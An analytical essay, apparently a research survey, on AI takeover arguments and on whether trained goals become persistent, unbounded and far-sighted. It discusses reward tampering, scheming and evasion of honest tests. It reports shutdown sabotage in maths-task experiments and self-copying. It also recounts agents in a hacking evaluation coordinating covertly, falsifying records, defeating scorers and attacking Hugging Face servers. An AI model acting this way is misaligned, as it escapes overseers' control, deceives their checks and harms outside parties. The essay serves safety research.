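The first half of Christiano's essay needs much less. It describes a gradual loss of control to systems that pursue whatever people can easily measure. Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a month and victims report 60% of them. Better policing would prevent 100 crimes and reduce reports from 600 to 540. Making crimes harder to report would lower the reporting rate to 40% and reduce reports to 400. A system that aims for fewer reports this month will choose the second option. Its goal is short-term and bounded (reports can't fall below zero), and other institutions can have entirely different measures. If enough institutions work this way, people may lose the ability to see what is going wrong and correct it, without any AI planning to take over.

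### Protecting a stream of reward

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, share Cotra's concern about reward but give more weight to self-preservation:

1. Developers train an agent to maximise reward.
2. A sufficiently capable agent gains control of the mechanism that delivers reward and gives itself the maximum. This is *reward tampering*.
3. To keep receiving the maximum, the agent has to stay in operation and secure the power and resources that this requires.
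4. People would want to repair the mechanism or switch the agent off, which brings it into conflict with them.

They cite Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) for the claim that combining tampering with self-preservation is the best way to maximise reward, if the agent can manage both.

This argument relies heavily on a long horizon. Suppose an agent has already tampered with its reward and gives itself 1 unit a day, but each day there is a 0.1% chance that people will shut it down for good. It can expect about 1,000 units in total. A successful takeover that reduced the daily risk to one in a million would raise that to about a million. But if the agent discounted future reward with a half-life of 30 days, the same takeover would raise the value of its future reward by only 4%, from about 42.0 to 43.8 units.

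Bengio and colleagues list a short planning horizon as one way to make agents less dangerous. They mean a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan, not on how far into the future it cares about. Either limit could prevent a slow takeover, but an agent that cared about the distant future would have a reason to get around a limit on its planning.

Capping daily reward doesn't remove the incentive, because the total still grows with every extra day. If the agent cared only about its average reward and already expected close to the maximum, it would resemble Bostrom's single-paperclip maximiser and would attempt a takeover only if success were almost certain.

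Copies of the agent needn't share a goal either, since one agent acting alone could tamper with its reward mechanism and defend it. But its desire for reward must last as long as the stream of reward it is protecting. Bengio and colleagues also worry about an AI that learns self-preservation by imitating people. Such an AI could resist shutdown even if it had no interest in reward.

Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative, *Scientist AI*, which would have no goals about outcomes in the world. It would estimate how likely explanations and predictions are, using a training objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the world. If this worked as intended, it would have no incentive to change the world to match its predictions. They would also use it to check the actions that other AI agents propose and block those that are too risky.

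### A superintelligence with strange wants

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for the most extreme conclusion of the five:

1. Developers grow AIs through training and can't choose in detail what the AIs will want.
2. Training on hard problems produces AIs that steer towards outcomes and get round obstacles.
3. The resulting wants will be numerous and strange, and at least one will probably be impossible to satisfy fully.
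4. A superintelligent AI with such wants would have a use for the resources that people depend on, and might see people as a threat because they could build a rival.
5. If such an AI tried to get rid of people, it would succeed.

The book emphasises insatiable wants, but its conclusion can follow without them if step 5 holds and a takeover has no downside for the AI. A short time horizon is also enough if the takeover is quick. However, the AI must want something that power over the world would help it get.

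It is less clear whether the AI's wants have to stay the same across contexts. Violet Hour uses remarks Yudkowsky made in 2021 to reconstruct an argument that they will. According to this argument, a system that behaves consistently must have some constant criterion for choosing what to do, and if it does useful work, the criterion must take account of consequences beyond the current episode. Since effective thinking is a search for actions with high-scoring results, the system will act roughly as if it had one utility function. Violet Hour accepts that the criterion may be fairly constant, but replies that it could be a rule that lets the prompts determine which outcomes the system pursues.

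If prompts determined what a superintelligence wanted, the book's argument would need changing. Step 1 would no longer explain why the AI's goal was dangerous, and the danger would come from the few sessions that happened to produce a dangerous goal. Catastrophe would then be an accident that became more likely with every session, rather than the expected result of a constant goal from training.

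Step 5 matters more to the conclusion than the form of the goal. A commenter under *The problem*, an online statement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's similar case, thought takeover would be about a third as likely, and the risk much harder to analyse, if people had three years to work with near-human AIs before clearly superintelligent ones arrived. That is only one person's estimate, but the scenario changes how AI develops without changing the AI's goals.

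### One takeover or many separate harms

A single agent can do serious harm with fewer of the four properties than a coordinated takeover requires. Christiano's examples are an automated company that takes the money and runs, and a law-enforcement system that starts seizing resources and resists being decommissioned. Each agent needs a goal about the world and a time horizon long enough to carry out its own act. The goal could come from a single prompt and be as modest as reaching a profit target.

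To take over together, many copies of an AI also need a shared goal or a deal that benefits each of them. Cotra's argument depends on this cooperation, because millions of copies of Alex act together. Yudkowsky and Soares can largely avoid the issue by assuming that one AI is powerful enough to take over on its own.

The collapse Christiano describes requires many systems to fail at once, but they don't have to plan it. Suppose a country depends on 100 automated systems and can't recover if 20 or more fail on the same day. If each has an independent 1% chance of failing that day, the chance of a collapse is practically zero. If a cyberattack raises each system's chance to 30%, a collapse is about 99% likely, even if the systems all have different goals.

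Systems with different goals might also end up sharing one. A commenter under Christiano's essay suggests that AIs could merge their goals and become copies of one another, which would let companies run by AI combine more cheaply than companies run by people. A country might then let a single AI control its whole economy, and that AI could eventually gain enough power to turn on everyone else. Competition produces the shared goal in this scenario, so the argument works even if the AIs start with different goals.

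The table shows how removing each property affects each argument. The two halves of Christiano's essay have separate rows because they need different properties.

| Argument | Predicted outcome | Same in every context | Unbounded | Long horizon | About the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: deceptive alignment | Takeover after training | Needed: the same goal must at least keep returning | Helpful: makes takeover more attractive | Needed: the payoff comes after training | Needed: the model must care what its developers do to it |
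| Cotra: reward maximisation | Takeover by many copies | Helpful: makes cooperation easier | Not needed: honest work doesn't always earn the top reward | Needed: must outlast the takeover | Needed: reward depends on records or people |
| Christiano: easily measured goals | Gradual loss of control | Not needed: each institution has its own measure | Not needed: a fixed target is enough | Not needed: monthly results are enough | Needed: systems change the world to improve the measure |
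| Christiano: influence-seeking systems | Many failures at once | Not needed: a shared shock is enough | Helpful: systems that keep growing crowd out the rest | Needed: influence pays off later | Needed: influence has to serve some purpose |
| Bengio and colleagues: reward tampering | One or more agents in conflict with people | Helpful: copies could defend the same mechanism | Helpful: every extra day of reward adds value | Needed: makes long-term survival valuable | Needed: the reward mechanism is part of the world |
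| Yudkowsky and Soares: superintelligence | Human extinction | Helpful: makes a dangerous goal the expected result | Helpful: small gains are enough if success is certain | Needed: but can be short if takeover is fast | Needed: power must help the AI get what it wants |

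## Whether training makes the properties arrive together

Suppose each of the four properties has a one-in-five chance of appearing in a newly trained AI. If they appear independently, all four will appear together 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴). If whatever produces one of them always produces the rest, all four will appear together 20% of the time, which is 125 times as often. Telling the properties apart would then do little to lower the risk, because developers could not train an AI to have some of them without the others.

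If the properties arose independently, at least one would appear 59% of the time, compared with 20% if they always came together. This is a drawback because some kinds of harm need only one or two of them. But independence would also let developers limit each property separately, for example by training on short tasks or by letting the prompt set the goal.

### Are goals without limits simpler?

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns that many training examples share instead of memorising each example. This *simplicity bias* helps to explain why they can answer questions they have never seen, and several researchers have argued that it also favours goals without limits. Suppose training scores a model on how many paperclips it has made by the end of an hour. "Make paperclips" and "make paperclips until the hour is up" can lead to the same behaviour, but the second goal has an extra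 clause, so on this argument training would tend to favour the first.

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* collects several versions of this argument. Hubinger thinks turning a model's early, rough goals into long-term ones would be a "really short and simple" change for training to make. Carlsmith discusses the idea that goals don't come with time limits by default. Xu argues that caring about something only in certain situations is more complicated than simply caring about it. Ngo thinks it is much simpler to specify a goal by its desirable outcomes than by constraints such as obedience.

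If they are right, one pressure could produce all four properties. In a goal, "until the hour is up" limits the goal horizon, "when the prompt asks for them" limits the contexts, "up to a thousand" limits the quantity, and "in this factory" limits the outcomes that count. A network that tended to drop extra clauses from its goal might drop all four.

Violet Hour replies that many ordinary goals have limits built in. Baking bread, winning a particular chess match and scheduling appointments that don't clash each have a standard of success, and once the AI meets it, it has nothing left to do. For these goals, the unlimited version needs the extra words, since "bake a loaf" has to become "bake as many loaves as possible, for ever". People usually pursue such goals as a means to something else, but Violet Hour doesn't see why that should matter.

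This reply works well for tasks that someone can finish, but less well for quantities such as profit, which have no natural stopping point. The simplicity argument therefore seems to depend on whether developers mostly reward finished tasks or running totals.

A simple goal can also need complicated machinery. A model that just follows instructions has to work out what each task requires and how its developers want it to behave. A model that follows instructions only to serve a secret long-term goal has to do the same, but it also has to store its own goal, work out from it how to act in each task, and watch for a chance to take over. Violet Hour argues that anyone who thinks the second model is simpler overall has a lot to explain.

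Even if training imposes a limit, the limit might not become part of the goal. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI* (Gillen and Barnett, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of an AI that tries to steal from people's bank accounts while learning to make money. The theft is penalized in training. The AI might then learn to make money honestly, or it might keep its original goal and add a separate filter that rejects anything resembling theft. Both versions behave the same way in training, but the one with the filter could later pay someone else to steal. A time limit could fail the same way if a model kept a long-term goal and rejected only plans that obviously ran past the end of the session.

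Carlsmith adds that a model's sense of time in training may not match calendar time. If a model always receives its score after a certain number of steps, it may come to measure time in steps instead of hours. Suppose a training episode has 1,000 steps of one second each, or about 17 minutes in total. If the same model later runs a laboratory where each step means waiting a day for a result, a goal that covers 1,000 steps extends 2.7 years into the future. The same 1,000-step horizon that looked safe in training could then leave enough time for a year-long takeover, provided the takeover needs fewer than 1,000 steps.

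### What ambitious tasks might leave behind

Gillen and Barnett are mainly concerned with AIs that can carry out research on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which took three years. Nobody can list the steps of such a project in advance, so developers have to define success by its outcome, and the AI has to overcome a series of unfamiliar obstacles to achieve it. This pushes training toward goals that concern the world and extend years ahead.

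They expect the resulting goal to have many components, some ambitious and some not. To be safe, every component would have to fall in the narrow range of "safely bounded but still able to do hard tasks", and they doubt that developers have enough control to achieve this. In one of their examples, an AI learns to run a factory, where influence over the employees is useful. Training can't easily separate wanting influence for the factory's sake from wanting it for its own sake, so the AI may end up with a little of both. Wanting influence for its own sake might hardly matter until the AI has a chance to gain far more power than it could get from running the factory.

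However, a large task doesn't require an unbounded goal. Gillen and Barnett's example of a success criterion for curing cancer is a treatment that removes every cancer cell from a patient's body and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. An AI might need years and enormous resources to find such a treatment, but it would then have achieved its goal. Ambitious tasks give a fairly direct reason to expect a long horizon and a large outcome space. They lead to an unbounded goal only if one of the leftover motives has no upper limit.

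The argument is weakest on persistence across contexts. Gillen and Barnett write that there is initially little reason for a trained AI to have completely stable goals. They imagine an AI that solves puzzles and takes its goal from each puzzle's description. When deployed, it might come across text that looks a bit like a puzzle description and adopt a new goal by accident. They think very capable AIs would have stable goals, because an AI has a reason to stop its current goal from being overwritten. Violet Hour objects that they don't explain how an unstable AI would become a stable one.

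Violet Hour also cites a forum writer called porby, who argues that broad training works against preferences that ignore the prompt. Suppose a model practises 10,000 kinds of task, and a constant desire for paperclips helps with ten of them. On the other 9,990, the desire is at best useless, and whenever it affects the model's answer, it will probably lower the score. Training will then weaken the desire. A preference that depends on the prompt avoids this problem because it is active only where it helps.

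This is a good reason to doubt that a persistent goal would appear by accident, but it has two limits. Training can penalise a preference only if the preference affects behaviour, and a deceptively aligned model would hide its goal by doing every task well. The protection is also weaker when training is narrow. An AI that spent most of its training on one huge research project would rarely face a task where the project's goal was out of place. So the training most likely to leave an AI with ambitious motives may also do the least to stop them from persisting.

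### Would an AI keep a goal it happened to have?

As in the werewolf example, an AI that has a long-term goal only some of the time might come to have it permanently. Suppose a prompt asks an AI to keep a company profitable for the next five years. Later instances will probably get other tasks, so the AI has a reason to make this goal last, perhaps by leaving them instructions or influencing its own training. If AIs generally acted on this reason, their long-term goals would also become persistent.

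*Two Tales* distinguishes two claims that this argument might rely on. The weak claim is that preserving the goal would make the AI more likely to achieve it. The strong claim is that preserving the goal would be best given everything the AI values. Suppose preserving the goal would raise the chance of five profitable years from 60% to 90%, and the AI values that outcome at 1. The expected gain is 0.3, so the weak claim is true. The strong claim is true only if the AI values avoiding what it would have to do, such as deceiving its developers, at less than 0.3.

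The downside could be much greater than that if the AI adopted the goal only because it wants to help the person instructing it. A lawyer may fight hard to win a case but will normally stop if the client decides to drop it, because the lawyer wanted to win on the client's behalf. Violet Hour thinks an AI's goals could depend on its instructions in a similar way.

The strong claim is more plausible for an AI whose most basic values are preferences about outcomes. But the argument was supposed to help settle whether training produces such AIs, so it can't take that for granted. The AI also needs some way to pass its goal on to later instances, which a chatbot may lack if its conversations leave no trace for them.

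### Merging many values into a few

The most direct route to all four properties is what Ngo calls *value systematisation*, in which an agent gives up some of its existing values to adopt simpler ones. He considers utilitarianism the clearest example. Someone might start with separate beliefs that keeping promises, helping friends and not causing pain matter, decide that these all matter because of their effects on wellbeing, and then abandon any beliefs that don't fit. The goal of classical utilitarianism applies in every situation, always favours more wellbeing, and includes everyone in the world, however far in the future they live.

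An AI that thinks about its own values might do something similar. However, Violet Hour points out that systematisation could just as well make obedience the basic value. Suppose an AI has learned to accept correction from people, along with many other values. Accepting correction is hard to express as a preference for certain outcomes. The AI might treat it as fundamental and reinterpret its other values to fit, instead of discarding it. It would then follow one principle in every context without wanting the same outcome in all of them.

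To predict how an AI would systematise its values, we would have to know which of them it finds simple and how much it minds losing the others. Violet Hour concludes that value systematisation leads to long-term, constant preferences over outcomes only if such preferences are simple, which is the disputed premise of the simplicity argument. Similarly, some people who try to make their moral views consistent settle on a few rules about how to act instead of becoming utilitarians.

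### Which motives training selects for

In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, Alex Mallen asks which motives would survive the whole process of training and selecting an AI. An action earns a reward, the reward leads training to reinforce the thinking behind the action, and that thinking then influences what the AI does in deployment. Mallen describes three main kinds of motivation that would do well in this process:

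- *Fitness-seekers* want influence over the deployed AI's behaviour, or something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want something that this influence would help them achieve later.
- A patchwork of narrower motives can add up to the same high-scoring behaviour.

Fitness-seekers, schemers and AIs with a patchwork of goals would all score about equally well, so other factors decide which of them appears. Fitness-seekers and schemers may have an advantage over the patchwork because each has a single goal that training reinforces on every kind of task. But a schemer also has to reason that high scores are worth pursuing only as long as they serve its long-term goal. If this extra reasoning never makes a difference during training, it might disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

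Mallen's argument supports persistence across contexts only in the sense that the AI follows the same rule in every context, since each reward-seeking instance wants a high reward for its own episode. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen's 2026 sequel, notes that one such instance would report another's misconduct if it were rewarded for doing so. The sequel also predicts that many fitness-seekers would be easy to satisfy and wouldn't care what happened years later, since their scores in training depended only on more immediate consequences.

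The table shows what each of these motives would imply for each property if an AI had only that motive. Mallen expects real AIs to have a mixture of them.

| What the AI wants | Same outcome in every context? | Unbounded? | Goal horizon | Outcome space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reward on the current episode | No, each episode has its own reward | Usually cheap to satisfy | Until the episode's reward arrives | The episode's reward |
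| High return on the current action | No, each action has its own return | Usually cheap to satisfy | The rewards that follow the action | Those rewards |
| Influence in deployment | Partly, since copies may all want to avoid being withdrawn | Costly to satisfy if it wants the most important work | Through deployment | Which AI does the work |
| A classic schemer's long-term goal | Yes | Yes, or high enough to need the world's resources | Possibly decades | The world at large |

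An action's *return* is the total of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards discounted. Language model training often gives a single reward at the end of an episode, so every action in the episode has the same return and the first two motives lead to the same behaviour. They lead to different behaviour when training gives separate rewards during the episode. Training with MONA, for example, would favour the AI that cares only about its current action. Such an AI might be safer, because a takeover would almost certainly need more than one action, although Mallen warns that its actions could still work together.

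Some training methods could also favour bounded goals. They often limit how much a single update can change the probability of an action, typically to around 20%, so beyond some point a higher return brings no further reinforcement. Suppose that point is a return of 2. A safe action always returns 1, while a gamble has a 10% chance of returning 20 and otherwise returns nothing. The gamble has the higher expected return, 0.1 × 20 = 2, but its occasional success is reinforced only as much as a return of 2 would be, so its expected reinforcement is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, compared with 1 for the safe action. An AI that always maximised its expected return would choose the gamble and receive less reinforcement than one that valued very high returns little more than moderate ones. Mallen suggests that this could favour an AI with a ceiling on how much it values return, or one that seeks influence directly.

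Even the constant rule might not hold outside training. Some fitness-seekers might act on the possibility that they are in training, however strong the evidence against it. Others might give more weight to their remaining motives once they were confident that nobody would modify them. That change could be good or bad, since those motives might include a wish to help as well as a wish for power.

Mallen stresses that fitness-seekers might not appear at all. Developers could prevent them, for example, through *inoculation prompting*, which means telling an AI during training that it may exploit flaws in the scoring. An AI that does so is following instructions, so training is less likely to replace its good intentions with a desire for reward. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen warns that AIs that behave almost identically in training can have motives that lead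 to very different results in deployment. He adds that his model leaves out the effect of reflection on an AI's motives.

Anthropic gives a different account in its *persona selection model*, also from 2026. It compares a language model to an actor or author who can portray a vast range of characters, including the assistant that users talk to. On this view, a character could be what persists across conversations. People with a stable character can still want different things on different days, and many of their goals are modest. If assistants resemble people in this respect, they could have a stable character without having goals that are unbounded, long-term or open-ended.

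### How the properties could come together later

Even if training first produces goals with only some of the properties, developers' attempts to remove those goals could add other properties. Reward-seekers are probably easy to notice at first. Redwood Research describes an "honest test", in which developers give an AI full control of its reward in an isolated setting and watch what it does. A reward-seeker that believed the offer would take the maximum, even though its developers might then not deploy it. An AI that wanted influence in deployment would refuse, because taking the reward would expose it.

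Suppose developers test 100 candidate models, of which 90 seek reward, nine seek influence and one is a schemer. If they discard 80 reward-seekers and none of the others, the share of models with longer-term motives rises from 10% to 50%. Continued training could produce a similar shift within one model. Training a reward-seeker until it passes the test might teach it to distrust the offer, or replace its desire for immediate reward with a desire to be deployed. Either change would remove the evidence of misalignment while leaving the model misaligned, and might lengthen its goal horizon.

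Reflection might have the same effect. If an AI mostly wants immediate reward but also cares slightly about the distant future, its reason to shape what it will want later comes mostly from that slight concern. Mallen adds that success could make long-term concerns more prominent. Once developers have deployed an influence-seeker, it has most of what it wants in the near term, so any slight concern for the more distant future could start to guide its decisions.

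A long-term goal could spread between instances. Redwood Research suggests that an instance might acquire an ambitious goal by chance, because its task is unusually large, or because it has covered up a mistake and now has to hide the cover-up too. More instances working on the goal would help achieve it, so the instance has a reason to pass it on through memory files, messages or shared code. An instance that only wants a high reward for its current task has no such reason. A long time horizon can therefore lead to persistence across contexts. The reverse doesn't seem to hold, since a model could seek reward for its current episode in every context without caring what happens afterwards.

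## What experiments and incidents with language-model agents show

Language-model agents now work unsupervised for hours or days, so researchers can look for the four properties in their behaviour. This behaviour can show which kinds of harm happen without a lasting, unbounded or far-sighted goal, although it can't alone establish what an agent wants.

### Holding a quantity at a target

A bounded goal makes an AI safer only if the AI respects the bound. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, would do so. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps in each of several text simulations. At every step it chose how much to consume or harvest, then received the result and a separate reward for each objective. All the earlier steps stayed in its context.

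| Task | Good strategy | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one bodily quantity near its target | Consume only when it is low | Both mostly succeeded |
| Keep two independent quantities near their targets | The same for each | Both drove one quantity far past its target in some runs |
| Collect two goods, each worth less the more you have | Split the ten units per step evenly | Both tended to put everything into one good |
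| Harvest a crop that regrows | Keep the stock high and harvest steadily | GPT-4o mini took too little, Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |

Some of the failures were extreme. In one run with two quantities, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly at first, then raised one of them by larger and larger amounts. By step 99 that quantity was 10,984 above its target of 100, and the model was still adding 325. It gained 325 points for consuming that much and lost about 110,000 for overshooting. In a run with two goods, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the first good from step 11 onwards. It earned about 254 points from harvesting over the whole run, compared with about 337 for an even split, and lost 460 points to the imbalance penalty in the last step alone.

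Neither model was maximising its reward in these runs, though the behaviour looks like runaway maximisation. An agent maximising its reward would have stopped. Pihlakas and Kuriakose present their results as evidence about behaviour and leave the mechanism open. The models may default to "more is better" under uncertainty, or treat the objectives as interchangeable, so that plenty of one makes up for none of the other. They may also just continue the pattern in their own recent answers, which requires no goal. For example, a model that has written 20, 25 and 30 will tend to write 35.

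The harvesting task gives some support to the copying explanation. Late in one run, GPT-4o mini repeated the harvest sequence 2, 3, 4 while the crop was at its maximum of 20, although it could have taken 5 at every step without the stock ever falling. A model trying to get as much food as possible would have taken more.

The study is still evidence against relying on a goal with a ceiling to make an AI safe. Both models could hold one quantity steady, so they could work within a limit, but they failed to keep doing so when there were two quantities. Adding a sentence to the prompt about the benefits of balance reduced the failures in the task with two goods but did not eliminate them. The models often behaved well for tens of steps first, so a short test would have missed the problem. However, Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose the published runs to illustrate failures and report no overall failure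 rates, and both models are weak by current standards. The simulations also offered the models nothing resembling power. Their behaviour became unbounded, but their task came from the prompt, ended with the run and concerned a few simulated numbers.

### Do models keep one goal?

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective over time. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave agents a goal in the system prompt, then exposed them to pressure to pursue a competing one. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments), but every model drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text as the context got longer, which resembles the copying in *BioBlue*.

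This measures how well a goal lasts within one context. An agent could hold its assigned goal for a month and then take up a completely different one in its next session. Drift also makes both a dangerous goal from a stray prompt and the goal the operator wanted less likely to survive a long project.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) comes closer to testing for a goal that stays the same across contexts. The researchers had models choose between outcomes in many different scenarios and checked whether the choices fitted a single utility function. More capable models made choices that fitted one better, and the researchers take this as a sign of emerging value systems.

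Consistency on this scale does need an explanation. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, and a model that chose at random from each pair would produce answers that fit a single ranking with probability

10!/2⁴⁵ ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one time in ten million. But the explanation might be that the model has learned consistent opinions from its training text. It could prefer saving ten lives to saving one in every questionnaire, and still do nothing about anyone's life when a user asks it to fix a spreadsheet. Violet Hour's distinction between a system whose choices we can describe with a utility function and a system that works by optimising one applies here. The study is evidence that models *evaluate* outcomes in a stable way. A takeover would require them to pursue those outcomes across tasks, which is a further step.

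*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) approaches the question through mistakes, by measuring whether a model's errors all push in the same direction. It divides error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is a tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance is a tendency to make different ones. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose two AIs are supposed to keep a room at 20°C. One always sets it to 23°C, so its bias is 3 and its variance is 0. The other sets it to 17°C half the time and 23°C the other half, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 9. Both have a mean squared error of 9, but error-incoherence is 0% for the first AI, which behaves as if its goal were a warmer room, and 100% for the second, which does not.

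The study found that errors became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. In a synthetic environment, variance also came to account for most of the error as models got larger. If this pattern continues, failures on long tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would be reassuring about the risk of takeover, which requires many coordinated actions.

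How reassuring this finding is depends on what counts as the same mistake. If three agents cheat on a test in three different ways, their answers vary, but all three are trying to pass. An average over many runs could also hide a rare but consistent goal. If 1% of a model's errors served one hidden aim and the rest were random, its error-incoherence would be close to 100%. The finding is therefore evidence against the idea that a persistent goal explains most errors in current models, but it is much weaker evidence on whether some of those models have such a goal.

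### Resisting shutdown to finish a short task

In Palisade Research's shutdown tests, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a very modest goal, which was to solve a short series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Under some conditions, one model sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97% of runs.

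The prompt sets the model's goal, full marks are the most it can achieve, and nothing after the last problem matters. Of the four properties, only a concern with the world outside the task is present, and it extends only to a script on the same computer. The break-even formula shows why such a modest goal can be enough to make the model resist shutdown. Suppose finishing is worth 1 to the model and being shut down halfway is worth 0. If it tries to disable the script and fails, it gets shut down anyway, so a failed attempt is also worth 0. The break-even success probability is then (0 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0, so any chance of success makes resistance worthwhile.

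This also fits Google DeepMind's finding that the sabotage stopped once the prompt made allowing shutdown the top priority. A model that accepts this priority succeeds by shutting down, so the harmless option becomes worth 1 and the model gains nothing by resisting. A model with a standing desire to survive would have had a reason to resist under either prompt.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes three claims that people might base on Palisade's results:

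- Some leading AI systems resist shutdown in some situations today.
- Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably do so too.
- Without substantial intervention, some of those future systems will probably resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

The experiments bear directly on the first claim, but even here the paper argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance. The third claim needs much more evidence, because a model that removes an obstacle to continuing a maths quiz hasn't had to weigh the quiz against a catastrophe. The shutdown request also gave no clear reason, and a model might respond differently if it understood why people wanted it to stop.

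*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) compared models trained directly by reinforcement learning with models trained on human feedback. In some cases, a model given the unbounded goal of making money tried to copy itself, so an instrumental goal followed from an unbounded one within a single prompt. A few such cases show that models can derive one goal from the other, but give little idea of how often they would act on it outside a test.

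### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The most serious incident so far began as a routine evaluation. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task names a software flaw that the AI has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions made it clear that no other method would count. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, without open internet access.

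METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

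None of the 898 tasks was about Hugging Face. The agents ended up there because a mistake in the test gave many of them an impossible task. The test included 198 tasks (22%) that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore roughly 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The break-even formula gives a simple explanation. If an agent has an 80% chance of passing honestly, and would fail if caught cheating, it should cheat only if cheating works more than 80% of the time. If its task is impossible, honest work can't succeed, so cheating is worthwhile at any chance of success. An AI that wants one paperclip, but whose owners will never let it have one, is in the same position. Longer reasoning may also help explain the pattern, since agents with hard tasks kept working for longer, and OpenAI found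 that agents were more likely to take part in the board the longer they reasoned.

### What the agents seemed to want

METR had AI agents analyse the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. Most had several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
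| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents were interested in the scoring program because they misunderstood how they were being scored. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting anything, and OpenAI's scoring would have accepted those flags. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would examine how they had obtained the flag, so they set out to defeat a check that OpenAI wasn't using.

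OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal solutions, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to understand the scoring. METR's analysis identified this as the primary motive of about 60% of the agents, compared with 30% for solutions and records. Both motives served the aim of passing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The actions did conflict with the purpose of the tasks, but the agents got the aim of passing from the tasks themselves.

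Passing is about as bounded as a goal can be, yet the agents' effort resembled the enchanted broomstick's, because each agent could always do something more to raise its chance of passing. Some agents did weigh the risks, though. One had prepared an attempt to tamper with the scoring, but it estimated that this would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its submission in more than 20%, so it removed the tampering and submitted its answer.

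The agents also aimed their deception mostly at automated systems. At least 20% of those METR studied showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% did so on a small scale. They were trying to fool the automated scorer, and they often reasoned about getting past automated security checks as well. METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to deceive people. An AI pretending to be aligned for the sake of a long-term goal would pay close attention to what its developers believed. These agents hardly seem to have considered it, which suggests that they were deceptive in order to pass.

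Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the plan. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

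### Cooperation between agents with different tasks

In this case, hundreds of agents with different tasks cooperated for days, although we might expect instances of a model to have trouble working together if each takes its goal from its own prompt. The agents believed that they faced the same scorer, so one general method of cheating would have helped them all. This shared obstacle gave them much of the reason to cooperate that a shared goal would have given them.

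One agent coordinated much of the effort. It had the same task as the agent that founded the board, and it received that agent's notes when the founder was running out of its computing budget. Nine of 30 agents that METR chose at random had at some point received work traceable to this coordinator. METR believes that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. But the agents had trouble cooperating. They overwrote each other's work, and one accidentally impersonated another.

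Some agents even risked their own success for the group. A few arranged for information about the scoring program to reach the board after they had submitted their answers and stopped running. One noted that it would never see the result and called the act altruistic. Taken at face value, this is a beyond-episode preference, since the agent cared about what would happen after its run ended.

Less striking explanations are possible. Agents that had seen the flag too early often believed they would fail whatever they did, so they had little to lose. One agent with a large remaining budget agreed to end its run for an experiment after reasoning that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Others may have treated messages from the board as instructions. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and thinks the habit spread to situations where the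 tool wasn't available. Even so, METR saw agents share discoveries freely with no clear benefit to themselves and did not notice any free-riding, which is hard to explain if the agents wanted only a high score in their own episode.

The behaviour also recurred. In May, during training, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note asking other agents to upload it, and others left more notes as they discovered the channel. In early July, OpenAI replaced the system the agents had been using for messages, which erased their notes. Within two days of the restart, agents had built a new message board. Their tasks ranged from finding a protein database to hacking a program, so they were using the same means to pursue different outcomes.

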